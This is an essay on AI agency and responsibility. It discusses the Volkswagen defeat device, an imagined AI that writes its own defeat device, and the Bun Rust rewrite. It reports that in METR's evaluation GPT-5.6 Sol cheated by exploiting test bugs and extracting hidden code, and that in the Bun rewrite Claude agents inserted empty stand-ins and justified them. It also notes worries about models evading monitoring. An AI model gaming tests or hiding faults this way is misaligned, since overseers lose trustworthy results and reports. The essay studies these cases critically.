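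The Volkswagen case shows why someone might want this middle category. Suppose a faulty sensor in another car happened to shut down the emissions controls everywhere except on the rollers of a test laboratory. The car's exhaust would be as dirty as that of a Volkswagen with the defeat device, but we would call the sensor defective and replace it. The defeat device, however, was working properly, and its purpose was to deceive inspectors. We can therefore condemn the design without blaming the code. Designs can be morally good in the same way. Automatic emergency braking, for example, takes over a task on which pedestrians' lives depend. Brey (2014) makes a similar proposal, calling the parts of a network that have moral implications "moral factors" to avoid attributing moral agency to artefacts.

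Tollon accepts the first two of Johnson and Noorman's conceptions but objects to the third, the engineering sense of "autonomy". His objection comes from Richard Alterman, who pointed out that when a run goes wrong, developers take the system back, fix it and run it again, so its performance is the joint product of people and machine. Tollon concludes that "autonomous" is the wrong word for how people design AI, although it may suit some descriptions of the finished system.

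Developers do work this way, and they seem to have done so at Volkswagen, where the defendants in the third Braunschweig trial are accused of helping to develop the software between November 2006 and September 2015. But the engineering sense of "autonomous" only implies that a machine can run unattended, which the software did in millions of cars, however often engineers had revised it. The objection also doesn't weaken Johnson's conclusion, because if people are more involved in a machine's behaviour than the word "autonomous" suggests, there is more reason to hold them responsible for it.

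His other objection is more serious. Johnson grounds moral responsibility in something mysterious and non-deterministic about human decisions. Tollon points out that this commits her to libertarianism about free will, the view that people act freely only if earlier events and the laws of nature don't settle what they do, and that some human decisions meet this condition. Many philosophers reject this view. If a person can be responsible for a fully determined decision, we can't conclude that a program isn't responsible just because its behaviour follows from its code and inputs.

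Johnson claims that computers do not *and cannot* meet the missing condition. I think Tollon's objection removes the support for "cannot", but it doesn't make the defeat device a moral agent. Tollon mentions several accounts of autonomy that avoid the dispute over free will, such as governing oneself or acting in accordance with one's aims. A program that opens a valve whenever it receives certain readings does not govern itself in any interesting sense, and any aims we attribute to it were those of Volkswagen's engineers. So Johnson is still right about the Volkswagen software. But Tollon expects people to eventually build machines that could set their own goals, and Johnson would need a different argument for those.

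### User, designer and artefact

Johnson and Verdicchio cite a much wider notion of an actor, proposed by the sociologist Bruno Latour. On his test, anything is an actor if it makes a difference to what some other agent does and some trial can detect that difference. The defeat device passes because it changed what the EPA's testers concluded, and measuring the exhaust on the road as well as in the laboratory reveals the difference. The laboratory's rollers and the emissions limit also pass. Latour's approach, actor-network theory, deliberately counts natural things and ideas as actors, along with people and machines. This may stop an investigator from overlooking a cause, but it doesn't help her decide whom to prosecute.

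Johnson and Verdicchio include only three parties. A user has a goal and delegates it to a designer, the designer creates an artefact to achieve it, and the artefact supplies the causal power. By "user" they mean whoever commissions the artefact. At Volkswagen, this was top management, which wanted a car that performed well and met the EPA's standards. The designers were the engineers, who produced the defeat device. Johnson and Verdicchio hold that all three were part of the agency behind the fraud, but that only the people were responsible for it.

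They report management's claim that the engineers realised the engines would never meet the standards without a significant investment, did not dare to say so, and added the software on their own. Even if this is true, management set both goals and created a culture in which engineers were afraid to report failure. That could make the managers partly responsible for a fraud they did not order. The triad draws attention to the managers as well as the engineers, but it can't show what Winterkorn knew.

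It is less obvious why the software should share in the agency. Johnson and Verdicchio's best reason is that the device also shaped the engineers' intentions. If such software had been impossible, the engineers would have had to give their bosses the bad news. But an unlocked till can also shape a thief's intentions, and hardly anyone would say the till took part in the theft. The difference is presumably that the engineers made the software for the fraud. That makes it an essential means of committing the fraud, and I'm not sure that "triadic agency" adds much. The triad also leaves out the drivers, to whom the fraud did €2.1 billion of damage, and the regulators, whose test was predictable enough for software to recognise. Johnson and Verdicchio call the triad a heuristic for tracing responsibility, and it works better as that than as a complete account of who acted.

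In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa agrees that only people are responsible but is more willing to say that AI systems act. She grants some of them a minimal kind of agency, because they are distinct from their surroundings and do things by themselves according to a goal. But that goal comes from people. An AI system can set sub-goals, but these serve whatever its designers built it for. Animals are different, because nobody designed them to survive and reproduce.

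Popa judges responsibility by asking which human goals a machine was meant to fulfil and which other norms it should not have undermined. In one of her examples, a toy robot learns to entertain a child by racing around the apartment and then runs into the child. The robot pursued its goal but violated a safety norm. The defeat device likewise achieved the goal of passing the test but broke the law the test was meant to enforce. Popa also notes that a company may pursue goals that are not in its design plans, and thinks regulators should hold it accountable when it does.

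Someone at Volkswagen intended the deception, so the software's behaviour is easy to connect with a human goal. The connection would be harder to make if the machine had developed deception as a sub-goal on its own.

### If an AI had invented the cheat

Johnson and Verdicchio imagine a future Volkswagen that has replaced its engineers with an advanced AI able to design software. The managers give it the goal of passing the EPA test without making the car more expensive. The AI notifies them when it has succeeded, and the car passes easily. Later, the EPA discovers that the AI has written a defeat device much like the one from 2015.

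The managers are still the user and the device is still the artefact, but the designer is now the AI. Johnson and Verdicchio hold that the AI has only causal agency, and therefore cannot be malicious or negligent. But the managers had hired human engineers to build it, so there is a second triad, in which two of the three members are people. If the managers asked for an AI that would solve problems whether or not the solutions were legal, they were malicious or negligent. If they asked for one that would stay within the law, the engineers may have ignored them. Or the engineers may have carelessly failed to ask whether anyone would use the AI where legal requirements applied. Johnson and Verdicchio leave open which of these people would be responsible.

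They also imagine a superintelligence that sets its own goals, designs the solution and carries it out, leaving no human in the triad. Even then, they say, we should trace the history back to the people who delegated goals to such machines without setting adequate limits.

The weaker part of their case for excluding the AI is the claim that it has no intentions. They write of an "ontological chasm" between computational artefacts and sentient beings, but admit that they have no decisive evidence against computationalism, the view that something computational could be the same as a human mental state. If computationalism may be true, a future AI may be able to have intentions.

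They also argue that responsibility is a mechanism for motivating people to behave well, and should fall on those who can make harm less likely. This argument doesn't depend on the AI's mental states. Fining the AI would achieve nothing, because it has no money to lose. Retraining it might stop it from cheating again, but somebody has to decide to do that and pay for it, and the threat of prison might persuade that person to do it before the cars go on sale. If AI systems ever behaved better because they expected to be held responsible, the same argument would be a reason to hold them responsible too. So it doesn't support Johnson and Verdicchio's claim that responsibility is *always* ascribed to humans.

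The argument from motivation could also justify unfair punishment. Suppose the managers had told the AI to obey the law, hired independent testers and measured the exhaust on the road, and the AI had still found a way to hide the emissions. Punishing them might make other managers even more careful, but it would be unfair in the same way as blaming the parent in the gift shop for the earth tremor. Johnson and Verdicchio avoid this result by asking what each person had thought about the possibility of an illegal solution, but by that test nobody might be at fault. This possibility, known as a responsibility gap, has been debated most over autonomous weapons. Johnson and Verdicchio are surely right that we will find a human decision if we go back far enough, but that decision may have been reasonable.

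Popa argues that learning machines need not create such a gap. When a machine learns to do something harmful, she says, its designers should take that into account and improve the design or training. This is good advice, but it doesn't show that anyone was to blame for the harm already done.

### A model that cheats on its tests

Johnson and Verdicchio's cheating AI is imaginary, but real AI systems have also cheated on tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June that it could not reliably measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated too much. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent set-up.

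METR counted a model as cheating if it improved its results by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies disallowed in the task. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

How METR scored these attempts made an enormous difference:

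| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating doesn't solve the problem, because it removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

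GPT-5.6 Sol closely resembles the imagined Volkswagen AI in one respect. It satisfied the check that people had set without doing the task as they intended, and no engineer had to write the exploits for it. But these were evaluation tasks and involved no real cars or drivers. The method of cheating was also different, because the imagined AI builds a car that behaves one way during the test and another way afterwards, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about the test that it was not supposed to have.

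METR's definition of cheating describes behaviour, so we can accept its findings without deciding whether the model intended to cheat. The findings matter for deciding whether people were negligent, because after this report a manager who gives a similar system the goal of passing a test can't easily claim that nobody could have foreseen a cheat. She also couldn't assume that telling it to obey the law would be enough, since METR's definition covers strategies that the task had ruled out. METR thinks prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so she would have some control over the risk, as would the company that trained the model.

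Someone outside the company would still have to find out. METR did its evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

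METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's bad behaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to evade detection. The EPA's laboratory results were similarly ambiguous, because clean exhaust during the test could mean either a clean engine or a defeat device, but the EPA could measure the same car on the road. METR says that checking whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which traditional pre-release evaluations do not provide.

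## Coding agents that rewrote a large program: agency as a matter of degree

In May 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner had AI agents translate Bun, a program he created, from another programming language into Rust. Bun runs JavaScript, the main language of web pages, outside a web browser, and people download it over 22 million times a month. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the agents took 11 days. He thinks the job would have taken three engineers about a year.

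Sumner is not neutral, because he works for Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude and bought Bun in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the job. But the code is public, and his critics have looked at it.

The agents did more than a thermostat does, but they had less say than a human engineer would have had. Some philosophers think that, for artificial systems in general, it is usually more useful to ask how much agency a system has, and in what respects, than to ask whether it is an agent.

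### What Sumner decided and what the agents decided

Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Zig programmers have to state when the program should release each piece of memory, and mistakes in doing this kept making Bun crash or leak memory. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. Sumner decided to translate all of Bun into Rust at once, keeping the new code as close to the old as possible and leaving improvements for later.

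Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide. Agents then went through the program's data and proposed how long each item should stay in memory. Sumner read over the guide and the proposals and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

The work ran in about 50 workflows. Each was a loop in which one copy of Claude did a task, two or more others looked for faults in the result, and another applied their corrections. At the peak, 64 copies ran at once. The copies translated the files, fixed about 16,000 errors that the compiler found, got Bun's commands to run and then worked through the failing tests.

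Sumner chose the goal, the method and the order of the stages. The agents decided nearly everything below that level, in the sense that they produced it without a person specifying it. They chose how to write each line, how to fix each error, and where to put code when two parts of the program depended on each other.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the output and changing the loops when something went wrong. About two minutes into the full run, copies of Claude began to interfere with one another by running commands that set aside or discard unsaved changes, so he had the instructions rewritten to forbid those commands. Later, when the task was to get every part of the program to compile, Claude replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments defending its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify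 it, and he says the problem stopped within a few hours.

He checked the result mainly with Bun's existing tests, which could run against either version because they are written in TypeScript, not Zig. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. On 14 May, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the new code into Bun's main version that day. *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* reproduces a comment from nine days earlier in which he said there was a very high chance that "all this code gets thrown out completely".

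Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, began using the Rust version of Bun in June. Willison (2026) found evidence of this by searching his installed copy for Bun's version number. Sumner's team released the Rust version to everyone on 20 August (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*).

### Two ways to measure agency

Writers on AI agents disagree on what to measure. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) compiled attributes from 21 scholarly works, including autonomy, goal complexity and "temporal coherence", which relates to memory. Two proposals arrange such attributes into an agency profile, which describes the degree to which a system has each one.

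Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness.** At a minimum, a system seeks out or maintains certain states in many different situations, so that ascribing goals to it helps us to predict it. At a higher level, it works out what each action would lead to, how good that would be, and picks the best.
- **Autonomy.** A minimally autonomous system can start acting without somebody setting it going. A highly autonomous one also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in.
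- **Efficacy.** This is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. A system that only gives people information has none, and one that acts only in a virtual world has little.
- **Planning.** A planning system has learned that some results are worth having because of what they make possible later.
- **Acting for reasons.** Dung calls this intentionality. He thinks it is enough for a system to have beliefs and to be able to reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

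Dung treats goal-directedness as necessary for any degree of agency. A robot that moved entirely at random might affect the world without anyone's help, but it would not be an agent.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) focuses more on regulation. It uses four scales, each from 0 to 5, for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and does not require a system to have mental states like ours. The autonomy scale adapts the one engineers use for driverless cars. Goal complexity rises from pursuing a single goal directly to generating new goals without limit. Generality rises from one task to everything a human mind can do.

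Their efficacy score combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. It amounts to a small sum. Give limited, intermediate and comprehensive impact the values 1, 2 and 3, and do the same for simulated surroundings, surroundings the system reaches only through people, and physical ones. Then

efficacy = impact + surroundings − 1

A system that can only observe scores 0 wherever it is.

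The table below uses both proposals. The numbers for AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 come from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. Neither paper profiles a thermostat or the Bun agents, so their entries are inferred from the published definitions and are open to argument.

| Dimension | Thermostat | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Bun agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal at most: keeps a room near one temperature | High: compares moves by where they lead | Minimal: predicting text is the goal that best explains its output | At least minimal: kept removing errors until the tests passed |
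| Goal complexity | 1: one goal, pursued directly | 2: one goal, but a long series of moves | 3: handles complicated requests, but cannot reason through the hardest | 4: thousands of repairs that had to fit together |
| Autonomy | 1: does one task automatically | 3: chooses its moves, but people start and end the game | 2: writes its own answers, but people prompt and check it | 3: carried out long series of steps, but Sumner started and corrected the loops |
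| Efficacy | 3: limited impact, but on a physical room | 1: affects only the game | 2: affects the world through its readers | 3: changed files directly, but a person had to merge them |
| Planning | None: has learned nothing about what leads to what | Clear: searches ahead and learned from whole games | Slight: carries nothing from one conversation to the next | Some: wrote guides for later steps, but Sumner set the stages |
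| Acting for reasons | No: has no beliefs to act on | Disputed: weighs outcomes, but cannot reflect on its reasons | Unclear: can state reasons, which may not be what produced its answer | Unclear: revised code in response to written objections |
| Generality | 1: one task | 1: one game | 3: translation, advice, coding and more | 3: the model can do many kinds of work, though this job needed few |

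The thermostat scores higher than AlphaGo on efficacy because it heats a real room without anyone's help, while AlphaGo only affects a game. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the scores as rough guides to risk, and this ranking fits that purpose, since a faulty thermostat can do more damage to a house than a faulty Go program can.

Under Dung's rule, one system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Among the four numbered rows, neither the thermostat nor AlphaGo has more agency than the other, because AlphaGo scores higher on autonomy and lower on efficacy. The Bun agents have more agency than the other three systems. But they don't have more than a Waymo driverless car, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score at 4 for goal complexity, autonomy and efficacy and only 2 for generality. If we add Dung's own dimensions, we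 also can't be sure that the Bun agents have more agency than AlphaGo, because nobody has shown that they compare outcomes the way AlphaGo does.

A profile lets people say exactly where two systems differ, and stops them from trying to rank systems that cannot be ranked. This seems to be its main advantage over a single score.

The entries are less precise than they look as numbers. A store of computer files doesn't clearly fit any of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's three kinds of surroundings. It isn't simulated, since the files are part of a real program, it isn't a physical space, and an agent can change the files without going through a person. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools a 3 for efficacy because it mostly works through people but can also act directly on computers. The table gives the Bun agents the same score, although Sumner used a newer model.

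Autonomy is even harder to assess. Dung says that ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy because it does nothing until someone sends it a prompt. Sumner started each workflow, but after that the loop supplied most of the prompts. Since the merge, he has also set up a program that feeds odd inputs to Bun around the clock and sends any bugs it finds to Claude, which proposes fixes for people to review. In August, according to Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Sumner wrote that most proposed changes to Bun now came from "Claude prompting Claude". If only prompts from humans count against autonomy, the Bun agents gained a good deal of it over the summer without any change to the model. This fits Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's claim that a system's profile can change with how people deploy it.

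The scores also depend on what we are profiling. One copy of Claude repairing one error has a simple goal. The 4 for goal complexity applies to the whole arrangement of copies and loops, and is partly due to Sumner, who divided the job into stages.

### Whether the goals belong to the system

A profile can record that a system behaves as if it had a goal and leave open whether it has one. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin thinks how a system learned can settle the question, at least for a minimal kind of agency.

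He compares supervised learning with reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, people give a program examples with the right answers attached. A program learning to pick out photographs of cats is rewarded or corrected for each answer separately, and its answer does not affect which photograph comes next. In reinforcement learning, the program's actions affect the situations it faces later, and training favours the behaviour that does best over the whole episode. A Go program may learn to give up several stones because doing so tends to win the game forty moves later.

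Both programs learn to give particular outputs in response to particular inputs, which would be enough for agency on criteria that Butlin takes from the philosopher Fred Dretske. The thermostat does not meet these criteria because it has learned nothing. Butlin asks for more than Dretske does. Only the Go program has learned to value a move for what it leads to, and he argues that this sort of learning gives rise to goals.

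The program's designers chose to reward winning, but the goal can still be the program's own, just as a person's goals can be her own even though her upbringing shaped them. Butlin is describing minimal agency, which he says does not require features such as emotion or reflection on one's own motives. His argument therefore does not show that the program cares about winning, or that thwarting it would matter to anyone.

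Language models are a mixed case. They are first trained to predict text, which is close to supervised learning because the model's guess does not change the text that follows. Developers then commonly add reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding a coding model when its program passes tests. On Butlin's view, any goals would come from that later training.

The empty stand-ins fit two explanations. Training may have given Claude the goal of making error messages go away, and replacing the faulty functions would be an effective way to achieve it. Or, as Sumner explains it, Claude misread an instruction to get everything to compile, which a literal-minded human might also have done.

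In other work, which Dung discusses, Butlin goes further and argues that some reinforcement learners act for reasons. The learners he has in mind represent what each action would lead to and how valuable the result would be, and use both to choose, so they act on facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals. Dung replies that this describes only the higher form of goal-directedness. Parts of the human brain make similar calculations when guiding an arm, and a person who can neither notice nor reflect on these calculations is not acting on them as her reasons. Dung's requirement is closer to what Davidson and other philosophers of action had in mind, but it may be too demanding, since young children seem to act for reasons long before they can examine them.

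Christian List defends a more realist view of non-human agents in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He compares AI systems with companies, states and other organised groups. On his account, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and the capacity to act on both. When a central bank raises interest rates because it expects inflation and wants to prevent it, List would take this explanation literally. He considers the bank's expectation and aim real because we could not explain its conduct nearly as well without them. He thinks an AI system can be an agent in the same sense.

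On List's account, the whole arrangement of 64 copies of Claude might be an agent even if no single copy is. The copies shared a written guide and lists of errors, which represented the state of the work. The loops kept them working until the errors were gone, and they could edit the files. Sumner read the output, changed the rules and decided when the work was finished, much as a manager does in a company, so if there was a group agent, it probably included him.

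Dung takes no side on whether his dimensions describe what agency really is or are simply a useful way to compare systems, so he does not need to go as far as List. The answer hardly matters for deciding how closely to watch a coding agent, but it matters more to anyone who thinks that agents deserve blame or consideration simply because they are agents.

### Objections to the scale and the label

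Luciano Floridi, who with Sanders proposed the three criteria that excluded the thermostat, calls AI systems agents but denies that this implies anything about their intelligence. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he argues that AI has separated the ability to complete a task from the intelligence a person would need for it. The Bun agents did work that takes skilled engineers a year, but on this view it would be a mistake to conclude that an intelligent mind did it.

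This is a useful warning against reading a high score as a sign of a mind, but it doesn't settle whether the agents lacked intelligence. One of the reviewing copies found that a piece of new code passed some memory to another library to be closed later, but released that memory immediately. The library would have used the freed memory and then released it again. The code had compiled without errors. If a junior engineer had found this bug, we would call that intelligent. Floridi can answer that his claim is about the process that produced the result, not the result itself. But then he needs to explain which processes count as intelligent without simply limiting them to those in human heads.

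The philosopher Maud van Lier instead requires that something be "up to" a system for it to be an agent. The thermostat does not meet this condition, because its maker and the householder have together fixed what it will do at every temperature. Much of the Bun agents' work was also tightly constrained, since they had a guide to follow and an old version to copy. When they did something Sumner disliked, he changed the instructions and they stopped doing it.

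Defenders of the label can point out that those instructions left gaps. Nobody told Claude to use empty stand-ins, and nobody chose how it would repair each of 16,000 errors. These choices were "up to the system" if that means only that nobody else had settled them. That reading is too weak, because it would also make the result of a dice roll up to the dice. A better one would add that the system settles the matter in light of what it is trying to do, which again raises the question of whether it has goals. The stronger reading, that the system could have done otherwise in exactly the same circumstances, leads to the same dispute about free will that was a problem for Johnson's argument. Van Lier's demand is therefore reasonable but difficult to apply without first answering the questions that the profiles were meant to separate.

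Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros reject the label outright for today's language models. In *Transforming Agency* (2024), they work from the enactive approach, which takes living things as its model of agency, and set three conditions:

- **Individuality.** An agent produces and maintains itself through its own activity. A bacterium has to keep feeding and repairing itself or it will cease to exist. A language model's answers neither create it nor keep it going.
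- **Self-set norms.** For the bacterium, some things go well or badly because its survival depends on them. A language model does not generate norms or goals of its own.
- **Asymmetric interaction.** An agent is the source of its dealings with its surroundings and keeps them going. A language model mostly waits for somebody to write to it, and they say that it fails this condition partially.

They conclude that ChatGPT is better described as a kind of automaton that takes part in conversation.

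The loops bring the Bun agents closer to meeting the last condition, because they kept the work going for days with few human prompts. They may also help a little with the first, since what one copy wrote in the shared guide affected what later copies did, and the system's activity therefore shaped its own later conduct. But the underlying model stayed the same, and nothing the agents did would have kept them running if Sumner had stopped paying for the computers. The norms came from him and from the tests.

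One reply is that these are conditions for being alive, not for acting. Dung argues that an account of agency should not rule out artificial agents in advance because of what they are made of or how they came to exist. Barandiaran and Almendros can fairly answer that their account does not. A machine that had to maintain itself and acted accordingly might meet all three conditions, though they argue that language models do not.

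Another reply is that the enactive account leaves out too much of what people want to know. Two coding agents could fail its conditions in the same way even though one can only suggest changes and the other can delete a company's files. A profile records this difference. The enactive account is better at explaining why it may be wrong to think that anything matters to either of them. The two approaches conflict over the word "agent", but we can use a profile to decide how to supervise a system and still accept that Barandiaran and Almendros have identified something the system lacks.

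### More code than anyone could read

A manager who wants to check a small program can read it. Bun had 535,496 lines, and the agents took 11 days, which comes to

535,496 / 11 ≈ 48,700 lines a day.

Suppose that a careful engineer can read 500 lines an hour, though doubling that rate would not change the conclusion. She would need about 97 hours to read each day's share. This estimate is low because it uses the length of the old program. The change that Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines, which would take her about 2,000 hours to read, or about a year of full-time work. At the peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so one minute's output would take her more than two and a half hours to read.

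Sumner read a lot of the code, comparing the Zig and Rust versions side by side, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies. But his control over the result could not depend on knowing what was in most of the code.

It depended first on the kind of task he chose. The new program was supposed to do exactly what the old one did, so nearly every line had a right answer, and the tests could check for departures from it. On one Linux system, the tests included almost 1.4 million separate checks. If he had asked for a better Bun instead of the same Bun in Rust, he would have had no such standard.

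He also worked on the process that produced the code. When a kind of mistake kept appearing, he changed the instructions so that every copy of Claude would stop making it, which was a much better use of his time than correcting the mistakes by hand. He also kept the final decisions. None of the agents' code entered Bun's main version until he merged it, and most users did not receive it for another three months.

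Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, doubts that this was enough. Kelley created Zig and has reasons to dislike Sumner's account. He points out that the same tests had failed to catch all the bugs that made Sumner want to leave Zig, and asks why anyone should trust them with a million unreviewed lines. He also disputes Sumner's claim that the team had been continuously testing the Zig version with random inputs, saying the team told him they were not.

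Part of the answer to his question is that a test may miss a memory fault that appears only when two events happen at an unlucky moment, yet still catch a mistranslated function that gives the wrong result every time. Most of the danger in a translation comes from faults of the second kind. The tests did miss some faults, though. By July, Sumner knew of 19 that the translation had introduced, all since repaired. One came from a line that ran in every build of the Zig program. Rust drops the equivalent line from the version that users receive, so the fault did not appear in the developers' own builds.

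According to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, critics said that some tests had been altered so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, which does not rule out changing them. Some changes would have been reasonable. One test gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and required it to return an error. The Rust version failed this test because it used less memory and read the file successfully. But whenever a test changes, somebody has to judge whether the program or the test was at fault. If the agents make that judgement, the test is no longer an independent check on them.

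The reviewing agents were not fully independent either, because they were copies of the same model that wrote the code and may well have had the same blind spots. However, they did not see the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, which should have made them less inclined to excuse its mistakes.

The shortage of human attention continued after the merge. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 1,277 open proposed changes from Bun's automated account on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. Some may have been abandoned or waiting for tests, but the total grew by an average of more than 60 a day.

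One of the 19 faults came from a temporary number that an agent left in the program. Bun stores long file names in blocks, and the Zig version had room for about 8.4 million names. When an agent translated this part, it set the block size to 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment marking the number as a placeholder until a later phase. That reduced the limit to 270,272 names. Every line went to two copies of Claude for review, and the full test suite passed, but the number stayed in place until real projects hit the limit. An engineer who read that line would probably have asked when it would be replaced.

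## The Air Canada chatbot: agency as something people attribute

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about the cheaper fares the airline offers after a death in the family. According to the chatbot's reply, customers who had already travelled could still claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong. The reply linked to another page of the website, which ruled out claims made after the journey.

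Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the refund within a week and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. An employee admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words". The two sides still could not agree, so Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal without a lawyer.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal decision written by Christopher Rivers, records that the airline denied liability for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called a remarkable submission. That wording is his, and the airline may not have meant to go so far. In his view, the chatbot was just a part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything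 on the site.

He also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He therefore held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

Rivers decided the case without knowing how the chatbot worked, because Air Canada did not tell him. An agency profile like the one for the Bun agents would probably have made no difference, since his decision depended on whose website it was and whether the airline had been careful. Some sociologists and anthropologists think that agency in general is something people attribute, and that it is a mistake to look for it inside a system.

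### A standing that others grant

On the relational view, agency is a status that people grant or deny to one another, and sometimes to machines. A retired referee in the stands may spot a foul as reliably as the referee on the pitch, but only the referee on the pitch can stop the game, because the league and the players accept her decisions. Testing the two referees' eyesight would not reveal this difference in authority.

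In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle defend this view for AI. They quote Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber, whose 2016 work on autonomous weapons argued that agency and autonomy are effects of how people talk about and work with machines, not inherent in the machines. They also draw on the sociologist Fabian Anicker and colleagues, who proposed in 2024 that researchers stop asking what agency really is and instead ask when people start treating AI systems as agents. Anicker and colleagues see agency as something a society licenses, and add that "not all entities can grant agency".

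Latour counts anything that makes a difference as an actor, but Timaite and Castelle tie agency to accountability. In their view, others can praise or blame an agent, and an agent can have a right or a duty to act. They looked for these elements in six definitions from the 1990s, including Franklin and Graesser's. All six imply that an agent can control its behaviour and direct it towards a goal. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes any accountability, because he expected agents to return favours. Timaite and Castelle conclude that it makes no sense to describe AI systems as having more and more agency, as if agency were a quantity.

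This conflicts with the agency profiles, whose defenders can reply that whether a program can delete files without anyone's approval doesn't depend on what people think of it. Timaite and Castelle can accept this, because they treat what an agent can do separately, as "flexibility". They deny only that flexibility without accountability is agency, so this disagreement, like the one between the profiles and the enactive account, is partly about what "agency" means.

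Like Resnik and colleagues, Timaite and Castelle warn that companies may use the label to avoid blame, especially if the law comes to treat AI agents as persons. They call this "agency washing". Air Canada's defence, at least as Rivers understood it, would have let the company avoid blame in this way.

### Whom people blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people judge causation and blame when an AI does harm. Participants from the UK and the US read a story in which an AI hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after a conversation with a user, Henry Brown. They then rated Brown and the AI from 0 to 100 on several questions, including how much each had caused the losses and was to blame.

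In the first experiment, 50 people read that Brown had asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had decided by itself to hack the bank. On average, they rated the AI 80 and Brown 42 for causing the losses. The average gap was 0.78 standard deviations, close to what psychologists conventionally call a large effect.

The second experiment varied the AI's autonomy. Three groups of just over 50 people each read a different version of the story:

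| AI's autonomy | What Brown did | Cause: AI | Cause: Brown | Blame: AI | Blame: Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Told the AI to get money by breaking into the bank's accounts | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| Medium | Asked for money, and the AI chose the method | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| High | Mentioned his political plans and need for funds, and the AI chose both goal and method | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

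From low to medium autonomy, the AI's causal rating rose by about 17 points (effect size 0.66) and Brown's fell by about 31 (effect size 1.19). From medium to high autonomy, neither rating changed by more than 3 points, and both effect sizes were below 0.1.

The first two versions differ in Brown's intentions as well as in the AI's autonomy. In the low-autonomy version, Brown orders a crime and the story calls him malicious, whereas in the medium version his request is innocent. When the AI's autonomy increased again and Brown remained innocent, the ratings barely moved. The results may therefore show mainly that people hold responsible whoever chose the crime, rather than that they hold an AI more responsible as it becomes more autonomous. Carro and Lagnado also emphasise that in all three versions people gave the higher causal rating to the one who had acted knowingly and without outside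 constraint.

People also judged humans more harshly than AIs in the same role. In a third experiment, the AI ordered Brown to hack the bank and he obeyed. Participants rated the AI at 56 for causing the losses, compared with 82 for Brown when he had given the order.

A fourth experiment added the AI's developer, who had either ignored the results of security tests or run too few of them. When the AI had chosen the crime, people rated the developer about as causal as the AI. Brown's rating fell, while the AI's hardly changed. In a fifth experiment, the story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When these components had chosen the crime, Brown's causal rating was only 25, about half his rating in the second experiment, where he made the same request to an undivided AI.

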